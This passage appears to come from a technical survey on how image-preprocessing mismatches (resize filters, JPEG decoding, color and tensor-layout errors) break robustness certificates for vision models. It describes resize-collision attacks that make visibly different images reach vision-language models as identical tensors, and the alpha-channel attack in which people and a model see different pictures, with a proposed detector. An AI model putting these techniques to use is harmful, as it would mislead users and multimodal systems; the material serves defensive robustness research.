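The parity of the pattern's starting position matters, because one pixel further along, the pattern lines up with weights 2 to 5 and the weighted sum is 126. If the pattern is multiplied by 20, so that pixels change by 20 and 60 levels, the misplaced version changes some output pixels by almost 10 levels, while the correctly placed one changes none.

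Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, use this pattern against vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They repeat it across selected rows to draw horizontal bands that a person can count. One image has two bands and another has three, so the correct count differs. The row pass of the resize turns the extra band into zeros before the column pass runs, so the model receives the same tensor for both images. They call this a certified pair. Here "certified" means that the two inputs are proven to reach the model as identical tensors, not that a label is guaranteed to stay the same.

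### Which resizes allow such pairs

A null-space pattern for a photograph must consist of whole numbers, because 8-bit pixels do, and rounding a fractional solution usually spoils the cancellation. Cakiroglu and colleagues avoid rounding by using the way the routines they examined store filter weights, as fixed-point numbers, which are integers divided by a shared constant. The conditions for cancellation are then equations with integer coefficients. Shrinking the image leaves more unknowns than equations, so a nonzero rational solution exists, and multiplying it by a common denominator gives whole numbers. By their theorem, every fixed-point downscaler has such patterns if the image is wide enough.

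The numbers may still be too large, since no 8-bit pixel can change by more than 255. For factors such as 2, 1.5 and 4/3, the theorem also gives a lower bound on a solution's largest entry. All solutions away from the image border are sums of shifted multiples of a single pattern, so their largest entry can't be smaller than certain coefficients of that pattern. For bicubic at a factor of 2, the bound is 3, which (1, −3, 3, −1) achieves. For Lanczos at the same factor, it is 63,150. At a factor of 1.5, it exceeds five billion for bicubic, bilinear and Lanczos.

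For other factors, the method searches windows of neighboring columns for short integer solutions and returns either a solution or a lower bound on their size. It needs only the resize settings, not the model. Cakiroglu and colleagues applied it to 20 bicubic configurations, each taken from a released image processor at a stated input and output size.

| Shrink factor | Configurations | Largest entry in the pattern found | Verdict |
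|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 3 | Pairs possible |
| 3 | 3 | 13 | Pairs possible |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | Pairs possible |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | Pairs possible |
| 1.5 | 2 | None small enough | Ruled out |
| 2.5 | 1 | None small enough | Ruled out |

The 17 positive verdicts cover settings for CLIP, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral, among others. The three negative verdicts are for Fuyu, Idefics2 and MiniCPM-V. Four of the 20 settings, including those for Fuyu and Idefics2, use sizes that differ from the processor's defaults, so their verdicts don't apply to the default pipelines.

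Changing the filter helps only in some cases. Among 28 combinations of filter and factor, the reconstructed integer matrix matched the library bit for bit in 27, and 26 received a definite verdict. Lanczos ruled out pairs at every tested factor up to 3.01 but allowed them at 6 and 8. Block averaging, which has the lowest possible gains in both norms, allowed them at every factor with a successful reconstruction. Low gain limits how strongly a change can affect the model, but it doesn't prevent visible content from disappearing.

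### Tests on vision-language models

The predictions held on complete pipelines. All 15 pairs built for Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced identical tensors, as did all 10 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. VisualPRM-8B was harder because it cuts the picture into nine tiles, which it shrinks by a factor of 2, and adds a thumbnail, which it shrinks by a factor of 6. A pattern there has to cancel under both resizes. The pattern used has a largest entry of 7 instead of 3, and all 20 pairs produced identical tensors. Another 24 pairs, six for each of four other processors, did too.

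Cakiroglu and colleagues checked equality by comparing cryptographic hashes of everything the processor passed to the model. They also compared the scores behind the models' decisions for 18 pairs, 8 on Qwen and 10 on LLaVA, and the scores were identical in every pair. VisualPRM returned invalid scores on all the hardware they tried, so the only evidence for that model is that its inputs were identical.

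None of the 147 control attempts produced a colliding pair. In 45, the pattern covered the same pixels with the same strength but lay outside the null space. In 30, the pipeline did not shrink the image. The other 72 rounded fractional solutions to whole numbers, and about 1% of the resized values still differed. The collisions therefore depend on exact cancellation and a resize that loses information, not merely on fine patterns being hard to see.

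When both images in a pair produce the same tensor, further reasoning about that tensor cannot help. A fixed critique procedure was right on exactly half of the images in 80 pairs. A new, higher-resolution crop can help because it gives the model new information, but cropping the central region improved the result on only 13 pairs, made no difference on 60 and made it worse on 7.

Certified pairs are harder to make from ordinary photographs than from synthetic images. Of 200 benchmark images, none had a native size that gave the processor an integer factor. After Cakiroglu and colleagues resized them to 896 by 896, 48 yielded certified pairs at the strength used above, and only 8 of those had clearly legible marks. The main obstacle was that a pixel near black or white can't change by 60 levels in both directions. JPEG compression on the way to the model also voids the proof unless someone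 rechecks that the decoded files still collide. A pipeline that passes images on at their native size can't be exploited this way. The experiments show that such pairs exist for released processors, but don't measure how often these pairs cause everyday errors.

The negative results are limited too, because they rule out only patterns that cancel exactly on every background. The final rounding can still give two particular images the same downscaled output when their sums differ slightly. For the factor of 2.5, the proof covers only patterns that repeat identically on the selected rows.

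### The set of photographs behind a tensor ball

A certified ball around a resized picture corresponds to the set of all photographs whose resized versions lie in that ball. For a 448-by-448 photograph, antialiased bicubic resizing and a Euclidean radius of 0.5 on the resized picture, uniform brightening moves the photograph out of this set when the change reaches a Euclidean length of 1.0, which is a third of a level per pixel. Adding the pattern (1, −3, 3, −1) at any strength keeps the photograph in the set until pixels reach black or white. On a mid-gray photograph, multiplying the pattern by 42 and repeating it over the whole image changes pixels by up to 126 levels, with a Euclidean length of about 286, but leaves the resized tensor the same.

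A raw radius of 1.0 is correct for this set, but it describes only the narrowest direction. In the wide directions, the certificate guarantees far more stability than is desirable. If an image with two bands and an image with three bands downscale to the same tensor, a certificate around that tensor guarantees the same answer for both, so the answer is wrong for at least one. Training a more robust model would not help, because the model already gives both images the same answer.

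A robustness certificate can cover two visibly different pictures even when downscaling does not cancel their difference exactly. The 72 rounded patterns failed as certified pairs because about 6,000 of 602,112 resized values differed. If each differed by a single level, the two tensors would be 0.30 apart in Euclidean distance, well inside a ball of radius 0.5. Those patterns came from shrink factors between 1.41 and 8, so a certificate can cover both pictures even at a factor that rules out exact pairs.

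## Why image libraries resize the same picture differently

The raw radii in the last section depend on verification and production shrinking the picture with the same filter. A team can use different filters without noticing, because image libraries use the same name for different calculations. If the verification script calls one library's "bilinear" resize and the production service calls another's, the mismatch m in the transfer condition is no longer zero, and on fine detail it can exceed 100 brightness levels. As before, figures without a named source are calculations from the filter weights.

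### One row of pixels, several results

If a row of grayscale pixels repeats the values 0, 255, 255, 0, shrinking it by a factor of 4 replaces each group of four pixels with one. Nearest-neighbor sampling that counts from the left edge copies the first pixel of each group, so the row turns black. Bilinear interpolation without antialiasing samples at the center of each group and averages the two middle pixels, so the row turns white. Area averaging uses all four pixels and gives 127.5, a mid-gray.

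Bilinear interpolation with antialiasing also gives mid-gray. Its filter covers eight pixels, with weights (1, 3, 5, 7, 7, 5, 3, 1)/32. The white pixels get the two 7s and the two 1s, which add up to half the total weight.

| Routine | Output value |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor, counting from the left edge | 0 |
| Bilinear over two pixels, counting from the left edge | 0 |
| Bilinear over two pixels, at group centers | 255 |
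| Bicubic over four pixels, at group centers | 286.9, or 255 after clipping |
| Area averaging | 127.5 |
| Bilinear or bicubic with a widened filter | 127.5 |

"Bilinear" resizing can turn the same row of pixels black, white or mid-gray, because the term doesn't specify whether the filter widens or where the routine places its sampling points.

### Whether the filter widens

In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) shrank a picture of a circle by a factor of 8 with several libraries. Pillow 8.0.1, a Python image library, widened its bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos filters to match the factor and produced a smooth small circle. With default settings, the computer-vision library OpenCV (4.5.5) and the machine-learning frameworks TensorFlow (2.0) and PyTorch (1.9) kept their filters at a fixed width. Their circles had jagged artifacts and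 resembled the output of nearest-neighbor sampling.

The resemblance becomes exact at odd factors, where fixed-width bicubic and Lanczos filters copy a single source pixel, just as bilinear does.

TensorFlow 2.0 had an antialiasing option, but it was off by default. The mismatch in PyTorch was easier to miss. PyTorch's interpolate function used a fixed-width filter, while the Resize transform in its companion library, TorchVision, used Pillow's. A team that trained a model with Resize and deployed it with interpolate would have changed the filter, even though both functions come from the PyTorch project.

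*A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (Shocher, 2026) tested newer versions of most of these libraries, along with the machine-learning framework JAX and the scientific Python library scikit-image.

| Library and version | Filters tested | Method when shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Pillow 11.3.0 | Bilinear, bicubic, Lanczos | Widens the filter |
| PyTorch 2.8.0, antialiasing on | Bilinear, bicubic | Widens the filter |
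| JAX 0.4.30, antialiasing on | Linear, Lanczos | Widens the filter |
| scikit-image 0.24.0, antialiasing on | Linear, cubic | Blurs with a Gaussian first |
| OpenCV 5.0.0 | Cubic, Lanczos | Keeps a fixed width |
| OpenCV 5.0.0 | Area | Averages over the area of each output pixel |

The audit leaves out TensorFlow and OpenCV's bilinear filter. It also shows only what PyTorch does with antialiasing on, which Shocher requested explicitly.

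Libraries can disagree even when they all antialias. Scikit-image applies a Gaussian blur whose width depends on the shrink factor, and this gives different results from a widened triangle filter. For example, a blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, followed by bilinear interpolation, turns the test row into a gray of about 135 instead of 127.5.

Even within one library, "bilinear" can have two meanings. According to Pillow's current documentation, a bilinear resize uses every source pixel that may contribute to an output pixel, while other transformations interpolate over a 2-by-2 neighborhood. Shrinking a picture with a general geometric transformation therefore uses the fixed-width filter that Pillow's resize used before version 2.7.0, as described in the release notes.

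### Where the pixel centers lie

A resize also needs a rule that assigns each output pixel a position in the source. Number the pixels from 0 and let s be the shrink factor. Three rules are common:

- The top-left rule places output pixel n at source position s·n, which lines up the centers of the first pixels.
- The half-pixel rule uses s·(n + ½) − ½, the center of the block that the output pixel replaces.
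- The aligned-corners rule stretches the spacing slightly so that the first and last pixel centers both coincide with those of the source.

When an image is shrunk by a factor of s, the top-left and half-pixel rules sample points (s − 1)/2 source pixels apart, or 1.5 pixels at a factor of 4. In the test row, this shift changes the fixed-width bilinear output from black to white.

With aligned corners, shrinking 400 pixels to 100 spaces the sampling points 399/99, or about 4.03, pixels apart, so they drift slowly through the groups. Output pixel 0 is black. The values rise to 255 by pixel 33, stay there until pixel 66 and fall back to 0 at pixel 99. The model receives a broad bright band that isn't in the evenly striped source.

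Turning off PyTorch's aligned-corners setting, as Shocher's audit did, selects the half-pixel rule. This rule keeps the resized picture centered on the original only if the output size is exactly the source size times the scale factor. In Shocher's example, a row of six pixels scaled by 0.47 becomes three pixels, and the half-pixel rule shifts the center by 0.19 of a source pixel. The top-left rule shifts it by 0.37 of a source pixel in the other direction.

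Rounding can change the output size. According to Shocher, PyTorch's convention is to round a fractional length down, while his own tool, ResizeRight, rounds up. In the ResNet-50 example, scaling the shorter side of the 517-by-606-pixel photograph to 232 pixels makes the longer side 271.9 pixels, which PyTorch's convention rounds to 271 and ResizeRight's to 272. The crop that follows hides this difference because it produces a 224-by-224-pixel image in both cases.

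### The cubic coefficient

Bicubic interpolation has a free parameter that controls how negative the outer weights are. Parmar and colleagues list −0.5, −0.75 and −1.0 as common choices. ResizeRight uses −0.5, and the last section's antialiased weights for a factor of 2 correspond to the same value.

When an image is shrunk by an even factor without widening the filter, a bicubic coefficient of −0.5 gives the weights (−2, 18, 18, −2)/32, and −0.75 gives (−3, 19, 19, −3)/32. On the test row, both results exceed 255, so an 8-bit routine clips them to 255. On a lower-contrast row that repeats 50, 200, 200, 50, the results are 219 and 228. Two libraries could therefore use the same filter name, width and sampling points and still produce values 9 levels apart.

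### Arithmetic and the order of the passes

Cakiroglu and colleagues examined resize routines that all use fixed-point weights (whole numbers over a shared constant) and differ only in how they round the final result. Other routines use floating-point weights. Shocher ran Pillow's resize on floating-point values, so one library can use different arithmetic for different image types.

Fixed-point weights introduce small errors. When shrinking a picture by a factor of 3, the widened bilinear filter uses weights that are ninths, which have no exact binary form. Rounded to multiples of 1/256, their numerators are 28, 57, 85, 57 and 28, which add up to 255 instead of 256, so a white picture comes out at level 254 instead of 255. With multiples of 1/16,384, the error on white is below 0.02 of a level and disappears in the final rounding. At that precision, fixed-point and floating-point versions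 of the same filter disagree only when a result lies very close to a rounding threshold, and then by one level.

Rounding between the row and column passes changes each intermediate value by at most half a level. The second pass can increase that error to at most 0.63 levels for four-weight bicubic with a coefficient of −0.5, or 0.77 for six-weight Lanczos. After the final rounding, the outputs can differ by at most one level. A one-level difference still matters for a certificate with a radius of one level, because r − m is then zero and the transfer condition covers only the unmodified file.

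Clipping between the passes can cause much larger errors. For example, a 4-by-4 block might be black except for its second row, which holds 0, 255, 255, 0. A four-weight bicubic row pass with a coefficient of −0.5 turns that row into 286.9. If the routine keeps this value, the column pass reduces it to 161. If the routine stores the intermediate picture in 8 bits, it clips 286.9 to 255, and the column pass gives 143, which is 18 levels lower. A routine that processes columns first never exceeds 255 on this block and gives 161 even with 8-bit storage. The order of the passes, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic, therefore changes the output when the intermediate picture is stored in 8 bits.

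### What happens at the border

When the filter extends past the edge of a picture, the routine needs a rule for the missing pixels. The resamplers that Cakiroglu and colleagues studied drop the weights for those pixels and scale up the rest. Shocher ran scikit-image with mirrored borders and left most of the other libraries at their defaults.

At the left end of the test row, two of the eight pixels covered by the widened bilinear filter fall outside the row. The first output pixel is 136.6 if their weights are dropped, 119.5 if the edge pixel is repeated, and 151.4 if the row is mirrored about its first pixel, a range of about 32 levels. The second output pixel is the same under all three rules.

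The border rule, which determines how a filter treats positions outside the image, affects more pixels when the filter is wider, but only two at each edge for bicubic and three for Lanczos. In the ResNet-50 pipeline, the crop from 232 to 224 pixels removes all of these pixels, because it cuts four from each end of the shorter side and more from the longer one. A pipeline that resizes directly to the model's input size keeps all the affected pixels.

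### Measured differences and certified bounds

The test row is an extreme case, since few photographs alternate between black and white at exactly the spacing that produces this effect. Parmar and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary pictures by shrinking photographs of faces from 1024 by 1024 to 299 by 299 pixels and comparing each routine's output with that of Pillow's bicubic filter.

The reported figures are peak signal-to-noise ratios (PSNR), a logarithmic measure in which higher values mean closer agreement. The table converts each figure into a root-mean-square difference in brightness levels, and then into the Euclidean distance that the same average difference would produce on a 224-by-224 color crop with values from 0 to 1. Both conversions are approximate.

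| Compared with Pillow bicubic | PSNR (decibels) | Typical difference (levels) | Distance on a 224-by-224 crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 45.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 37.66 | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| PyTorch bilinear | 37.66 | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| Nearest neighbor | 35.16 | 4.5 | 6.8 |

Certified L∞ bounds for images usually lie between one level, as in VNN-COMP's benchmark of small photographs, and the 8 levels common in attack tests. The largest difference in a picture is at least its root-mean-square difference, so a typical switch from Pillow's bicubic filter to PyTorch's fixed-width bilinear filter changes at least one pixel value by more than 3 levels. Certificates for one, two or three levels then no longer apply.

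The certificate probably also fails for a bound of 8 levels, though the averages alone don't prove it. All these filters reproduce flat areas exactly, apart from rounding, so the differences concentrate at edges and in fine texture, where they must be well above average. Measuring m on the reference file would show whether the certificate fails.

L2 certificates fare worse, because a distance of 5.1 exceeds even the largest radius in the ImageNet table of Cohen and colleagues, which is 3.0. Even switching between Pillow's bilinear and bicubic filters produces a distance of 2.0, four times the radius of 0.5 in the earlier examples. The faces were shrunk by a factor of about 3.4. Other pictures and factors would give different distances, but these exceed the radii by a wide margin.

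The largest possible difference between two filters' outputs, over all pictures, can also be calculated from their weights alone. If each filter's weights add up to 1, the outputs can differ by at most 127.5 levels times the sum of the absolute differences between the weights. For fixed-width bilinear and area averaging at a factor of 4, the maximum is 191 levels in two dimensions. The difference is this large when the four central pixels of a 4-by-4 block are white and the rest are black.

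### Matching the resize or improving it

Parmar and colleagues studied how image generators are evaluated, mainly using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). The FID compares the statistics of features that a fixed neural network extracts from two collections of pictures, and it is 0 when those statistics are identical. When they resized the same real faces with Pillow's bicubic filter and with PyTorch's bilinear filter, the FID between the two sets was 4.36. This was higher than the FID of 2.98 between real faces and faces from StyleGAN2, a strong generator at the time, when both collections were resized with Pillow's bicubic filter.

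Using the aliased PyTorch filter on both collections gave an FID of 2.75, close to the 2.98 from Pillow. Mixing the two filters gave 7.45, so the large errors came from the mismatch rather than from either filter.

Parmar and colleagues recommend a consistent resize that also antialiases, and they chose Pillow's bicubic filter. For a certified model, consistency and antialiasing can conflict. If the certificate assumes a fixed-width filter, switching production to an antialiasing one makes m larger, and the team has to certify again with the new filter. Keeping the fixed-width filter for both certification and production preserves the certificate, but most of the source pixels then have no effect on the model's input.

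Shocher's theory casts doubt on whether any library's resize is the correct one. He derives the filter that would reproduce what a given camera records when it zooms out, and proves that widening one filter in proportion to the shrink factor can't match any physical camera at two successive factors, such as 2 and 4. Antialiasing in Pillow, PyTorch and JAX roughly follows this widening rule. Their results may look better than those of a fixed-width filter, but there is no optical reason to treat any one of these libraries as the reference for the others.

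### Shrinking in one step or several

Two pipelines can use the same library, version and filter and still produce different tensors if one of them shrinks the picture in stages. This could happen if an upload service stores a reduced copy and the model's preprocessing shrinks it again. On the test row, shrinking by a factor of 4 in a single fixed-width bilinear resize gives white, while shrinking by a factor of 2 twice gives mid-gray, because the first resize averages each black pixel with a white neighbor.

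Shocher cropped 50 photographs to 2047 by 2047 pixels and shrank them to 255 by 255, either directly or in two to five steps. The direct and multi-step results differed for every library, enough to change some classifiers' predictions. The differences come from the filters, the sampling positions and the borders, not from 8-bit storage, because all values stayed in floating point without rounding or clipping between steps.

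The comparison is between paths within each library, so it doesn't measure how much the libraries differ. Some combinations do agree across paths. Area averaging by 2 twice gives the same result as area averaging by 4 if the blocks line up and nothing is rounded in between. Shocher's camera-based filters also gave nearly the same result along every path, but a team would still need to use them in both verification and production.

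## Differences in image decoding, color handling and tensor layout

Two pipelines with identical resizing code can give the model different tensors if they decode the file, convert its colors or arrange its numbers differently. Mistakes in these steps can change pixel values by anything from a single brightness level to almost the full scale. As before, figures without a named source are calculations. Many use the same example, an orange pixel with red, green and blue values of (200, 120, 40).

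### The inverse cosine transform

JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 values and describes each block by 64 coefficients, the strengths of 64 wave patterns. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. To rebuild the block, the decoder multiplies each number by its step size, then adds up the patterns at those strengths. This last step is the inverse discrete cosine transform (inverse DCT). *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that the inverse DCT accounts for most of the computation in decoding, and some libraries use a faster, less exact version. As Li and colleagues point out, the JPEG standard doesn't require decoders to produce bit-identical output.

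The manual of the JPEG library libjpeg-turbo describes two integer methods for decoding, one accurate and one fast. Their outputs should look almost the same for images saved at a quality of 85 or below. At quality 97, the fast method generally loses 4 to 6 decibels of PSNR, which makes its error 1.6 to 2 times as large. If the accurate method is typically off by one intensity level and the extra error is independent of that, the two outputs differ by 1.2 to 1.7 levels. On a 224-by-224 crop that needs no resizing, that difference is a Euclidean distance of 1.9 to 2.6 on the 0-to-1 scale, several times a certified radius of 0.5.

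The manual describes the fast method as a legacy feature and notes that both integer methods run at similar speed on recent x86 processors, so there is little reason left to accept the fast method's error. However, Li and colleagues found in 2019 that TensorFlow's default method varied between systems, so the same script could decode a file differently on two machines.

According to the manual, floating-point results may vary between machines, whereas the integer methods should give the same results everywhere. The consistency of the integer methods depends on the processor-specific code being correct. According to its change log, libjpeg-turbo 3.2 beta1 removed code for MIPS processors, partly because developers had already had to disable some modules to prevent accuracy problems.

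JPEG's quantized coefficients also limit which files a certificate covers. In a grayscale JPEG with a step size of 16 for every coefficient, changing even one coefficient by one step changes the 64 pixels of its block by at least 2 levels in root-mean-square terms, because the transform preserves Euclidean length. At least one pixel then changes by 2 levels or more, unless clipping reduces the change. A certificate for pixel changes of up to one level therefore covers no other JPEG with the same step sizes that decodes to a different picture.

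### Filling in the missing color

A color JPEG usually stores a brightness value, Y, for each pixel, but only one pair of color differences, Cb and Cr, for each block of 2 by 2 pixels. The decoder fills in the missing color values, a step called chroma upsampling. By default, libjpeg-turbo interpolates between neighboring color values. A faster option repeats each value over its block. In the Independent JPEG Group's original JPEG library, the source file *jdmerge.c* combines this repetition with the color conversion to save work.

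According to the manual, the visual impact of the faster option is often very small, but its effect on a certificate can be large. Suppose a gray area with pixels of (100, 100, 100) borders a red area of the same brightness with pixels of (212, 43, 100), and the border falls between two blocks. Repeating the color values keeps the edge sharp. A smooth method that gives the nearer color value a weight of ¾ and the farther one ¼ changes the last red pixel to (184, 57, 100) and the first gray one to (128, 86, 100), so both differ from the sharp version by 28 levels in red and 14 in green. The two methods agree in areas of uniform color.

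Wang and colleagues say that mismatched decoders and resizers change pixel values by at most one level. That is plausible for two decoders with accurate inverse DCTs, but not for decoders that upsample color differently. The resize differences in the last section are also far larger than one level.

A libjpeg-turbo decoder can also save time by shrinking an image to a given number of eighths of its original width and height during decoding. This adds a resize that doesn't appear in the pipeline's resizing code.

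### From brightness and color differences to RGB

The usual JPEG conversion computes red as Y + 1.402 × (Cr − 128), with similar formulas for green and blue. Li and colleagues found a coefficient of 1.402 in the Python image library PIL and 1.403 in OpenCV. Because the magnitude of Cr − 128 is at most 128, the two red values differ by at most 0.13 before rounding to integers and by at most 1 afterward.

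Hardware decoders can introduce larger errors. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of mismatches between training and deployment, reports that many of them, including Microsoft's DirectX Video Acceleration and Huawei's Ascend 310 chip, output NV12. This video format stores 8 bits of brightness per pixel and one pair of color values per 2-by-2 block, for an average of 12 bits per pixel. Most networks train on RGB images, so the deployed pipeline needs an extra conversion from NV12 to RGB.

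Video formats often use a limited range, in which black is 16 and white is 235, while JPEG normally uses the full range from 0 to 255. Even a correct conversion to limited range and back loses information, because 256 gray levels are mapped to 220 codes. With the formulas in *SysNoise*, the round trip changes red and green by at most one level and blue by at most two, if every pixel keeps its own color values.

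A pipeline that applies the full-range formula to limited-range data turns black into 16 and white into 235 but moves a mid-gray of 128 only to 126, so the picture looks slightly hazy. The opposite mistake turns values below 16 black and values above 235 white, and spreads the grays in between by a factor of 1.16. This spreading reduces the raw radius even before the shift in values is subtracted.

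The color formulas can also follow different standards. JPEG uses the coefficients from BT.601, while high-definition video generally uses those from the newer BT.709. Decoding BT.601 data with BT.709 coefficients changes the orange pixel by about 8 levels but leaves gray pixels unchanged.

### Three formulas for gray

A model for grayscale pictures needs one number per pixel. The BT.601 formula, 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B, converts the orange pixel to 135. The BT.709 weights (0.2126, 0.7152 and 0.0722) give 131, and a plain average gives 120. For pure blue, the three results are 29, 18 and 85. A JPEG decoder can also return the luma channel, Y, directly. This matches the BT.601 result except where converting to RGB would have clipped or rounded a value.

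Each grayscale formula has an L∞ gain of 1 and a null space, as does downscaling with a filter that has no negative weights. Under BT.601, a red of (200, 50, 50) and a green of (50, 126, 50) both round to a gray of 95. A certificate for a grayscale model therefore covers replacing one color with the other, which would be a poor guarantee for a classifier that must tell red traffic lights from green ones.

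### Swapped channels

OpenCV loads images with their channels in blue, green, red (BGR) order, as do the older frameworks Caffe and Caffe2. TensorFlow and PyTorch models generally expect RGB. If a team trains and certifies a model on RGB tensors, but the production code loads images with OpenCV without reordering the channels, the model receives input with red and blue swapped.

Swapping two channels preserves the largest difference in levels between two images, their Euclidean distance and the number of values that differ, so the gain is exactly 1 in every norm used here. But the swap moves the image away from the point the verifier certified. The orange pixel (200, 120, 40) becomes the blue pixel (40, 120, 200), a shift m of 160 levels. With a certified radius r of 8 levels, r − m is −152, so the transfer condition gives no guarantee even for the unmodified file.

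In L∞, m is the largest difference between the red and blue values of any pixel in the picture. A gray photograph has m = 0 and keeps its full certificate. Tests that only measure how far small perturbations move the tensor would miss the fault on both gray and colored pictures. To find it, a team has to compare the two tensors made from the same colorful file.

### Reshaping where a transpose is needed

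Image libraries usually store a picture with the channels last, so memory holds the red, green and blue values of the first pixel, then those of the second, and so on. PyTorch's channel-first layout puts all the red values before all the green ones. Converting between the two requires a transpose, which reorders the values, whereas a reshape keeps their order and only changes how the program divides them into rows and channels. Both operations produce a 3 × 224 × 224 tensor, so checking the shape doesn't show which one was used.

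A mistaken reshape fills the supposed red channel with the first third of the memory, which is the top third of the picture with its colors interleaved. The green channel gets the middle third and the blue channel the bottom third. A uniformly orange crop becomes a repeating pattern of (200, 120, 40), (120, 40, 200) and (40, 200, 120). Li and colleagues gave the same picture in both layouts to Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on channel-last tensors, and got very different predictions.

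Transposing the wrong axes is a less drastic mistake. Reversing the order of all three axes puts the channels first, as intended, but also swaps height and width. If the crop is square, the shape is still correct, and the model receives the image mirrored across its diagonal. Reshaping and transposing only rearrange values, so their gain is 1, as with a channel swap.

### Converting bytes to floating-point numbers

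Normalization involves fractions and negative numbers, which an unsigned byte cannot hold. Li and colleagues found that the result depends on whether normalization comes before or after conversion to floating point. If the code subtracts a mean of 128 while the values are still bytes, 128 becomes 0 but 127 wraps around to 255, so two neighboring shades of gray end up 255 levels apart. Dividing by a standard deviation of 58 in integer arithmetic then leaves only the values 0 to 4.

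Converting pixel values back to bytes can also cause a mismatch. Li and colleagues note that programming languages truncate 255x instead of rounding it, where x is a pixel value on the 0-to-1 scale. If one pipeline truncates after a resize and another rounds, about half the values differ by one level. Over a 224-by-224 color crop, the Euclidean distance is about 274 levels, or 1.08 on the 0-to-1 scale. The two images look the same, but this distance exceeds a certified radius of 0.5, so the certificate for one does not cover the other.

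A pipeline can easily divide by 255 twice, for example when a conversion function already does it or an exported model includes the division as its first layer. All values then lie between 0 and 0.0039, and after ImageNet normalization, every picture is almost uniformly black. The gain falls by a factor of 255, so the same tensor radius corresponds to a raw radius 255 times larger. Any two pictures produce tensors that differ by at most 0.0175 in L∞. A certified radius of 0.03 around one of these tensors therefore proves that the deployed system gives every possible picture the same label.

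Leaving out the division multiplies the gain by 255 instead. A red value of 200 becomes 871 after normalization, when it should be 1.31.

### Color profiles and gamma

The same pixel values can represent different colors. An embedded color profile, usually in the ICC format, specifies which colors they represent. Software can use the profile to convert the pixels, copy the profile unchanged or ignore it. The command-line tools in libjpeg-turbo 3.2 beta1 copy the profile by default when they convert between JPEG and PNG.

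Suppose a phone saves the orange pixel as (200, 120, 40) in Display P3, a color space with a wider range than the common sRGB. Converting it to sRGB gives about (213, 115, 0). A pipeline that ignores the color profile passes on the original values, which differ from the converted ones by about 40 levels in blue.

Gamma is the curve that relates stored values to amounts of light. In sRGB, the curve gives dark shades more of the 256 levels than a linear scale would. A pipeline that converts to linear light before passing the picture to the model turns the orange pixel into (147, 48, 5). This conversion enlarges small changes near white by a factor of about 2.3 and shrinks those near black by a factor of 12.9. The reverse conversion, from linear light to sRGB, enlarges small changes near black by 12.9, so a small certified radius can shrink by that factor in dark areas.

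Gamma also affects resizing. Averaging a black and a white pixel gives 127.5 if the routine averages the stored values, and about 188 if it averages linear light intensities and re-encodes the result. Two pipelines with the same filter, sampling points and output format can therefore differ by about 60 levels on fine detail.

JPEG itself has no field for the color space, so the decoder infers it from markers that two common conventions add to the file. The libjpeg-turbo manual calls this "something of a guess". If other software strips or miswrites the markers, the decoder may apply the wrong conversion. Adobe Photoshop also appears to invert the values in CMYK files, which store amounts of printing ink, so that 0 means full ink. libjpeg-turbo leaves the correction to the application, and without it the image looks something like a photographic negative.

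### Orientation tags and 16-bit files

A phone held sideways may save the picture as the sensor recorded it and add a tag with the required rotation. Some image readers rotate the pixels when they load the file, and others return them as stored. The picture looks upright in a viewer that applies the tag, but the model may receive it sideways. After a square center crop, both versions have the same shape and contain the same part of the scene. Rotation is another rearrangement with a gain of 1 and, for most pictures, a large m.

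Image files with 16 bits per channel store values up to 65,535. If a pipeline divides these values by 255, white becomes 257 instead of 1. Code that first converts the values to 8 bits can either divide by 257 and round or keep only the upper byte. The results of these two methods differ by at most one level. Keeping the lower byte by mistake turns a smooth gradient into repeated stripes.

Some scanners record 12-bit values, up to 4,095, and store them in 16-bit files. If software scales these values by the full 16-bit range, the brightest pixel comes out at about 16 out of 255 and the picture is almost black. libjpeg-turbo 3.2 beta1 avoids this by scaling lower-precision data up when it writes a 16-bit PNG. The same release can decode an ordinary 8-bit JPEG into 12-bit values to recover detail in shadows. Later code that still divides by 255 would produce values up to about 16 instead of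 1.

### Discarded alpha channels

PNG and several other formats can store a fourth value per pixel, the alpha channel, which controls opacity. A viewer uses it to blend the stored color with the background, so a black pixel with 50% opacity appears mid-gray on a white page. A pipeline that discards the alpha channel passes on black instead.

Xia and Chen (2025), in *AlphaDog*, examined 100 image-recognition systems, 80 open-source and 20 commercial cloud services. They found that 98 discard the alpha channel. The other two, Google Cloud Vision and Bard, blend the picture with a plain white or black background. An attacker can therefore make a file that shows a person one picture and gives the model another. In one demonstration, people saw a 20 mph speed-limit sign that ChatGPT-4 read as 75 mph.

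The attack needs no access to the model, because it exploits only the loading code. Xia and Chen made 6,500 attack images, including 500 for systems that blend in a background. They report that the attack worked on every system, with every file format the system accepted. The success rate was high because each model received a clear, undistorted picture and classified it as it normally would. Adversarial training wouldn't help, and a robustness certificate computed at run time would correctly certify the label of the hidden picture.

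The attack works only on gray pictures or gray parts of color pictures, since a single alpha value affects all three channels equally. The disguise also depends on the viewer's background color. All 20 participants in a test recognized the intended visible picture and noticed nothing odd, but the attack assumes a white background for these images, which browsers use, while Windows 10 Photos and Preview on the Mac use gray. Xia and Chen cite a mean squared error below 0.08 on gray backgrounds as further evidence that the attack stays hidden, but this limit is weak evidence because an error of 0.08 corresponds to a typical difference of 72 levels. The survey of systems may also be out of date, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft told Xia and Chen that they were working on the problem.

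As a defense, Xia and Chen propose a detector that compares the brightness histogram of the image without its alpha channel with histograms of the image blended with each of 256 gray backgrounds. It flags the file if any of these overlaps the first histogram by less than 5%. The detector classified 1,000 ordinary PNG files and 1,000 attack images without error, but it could still flag some harmless files. For example, if a line drawing on a transparent background has black stored in its hidden pixels and its lines cover less than 5% of the area, the image is entirely black without alpha and almost entirely white on a white page. A stricter alternative is to reject transparent files, or to blend each one with a fixed background once and show that version to both the person and the model.

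### Which mismatches a test set reveals

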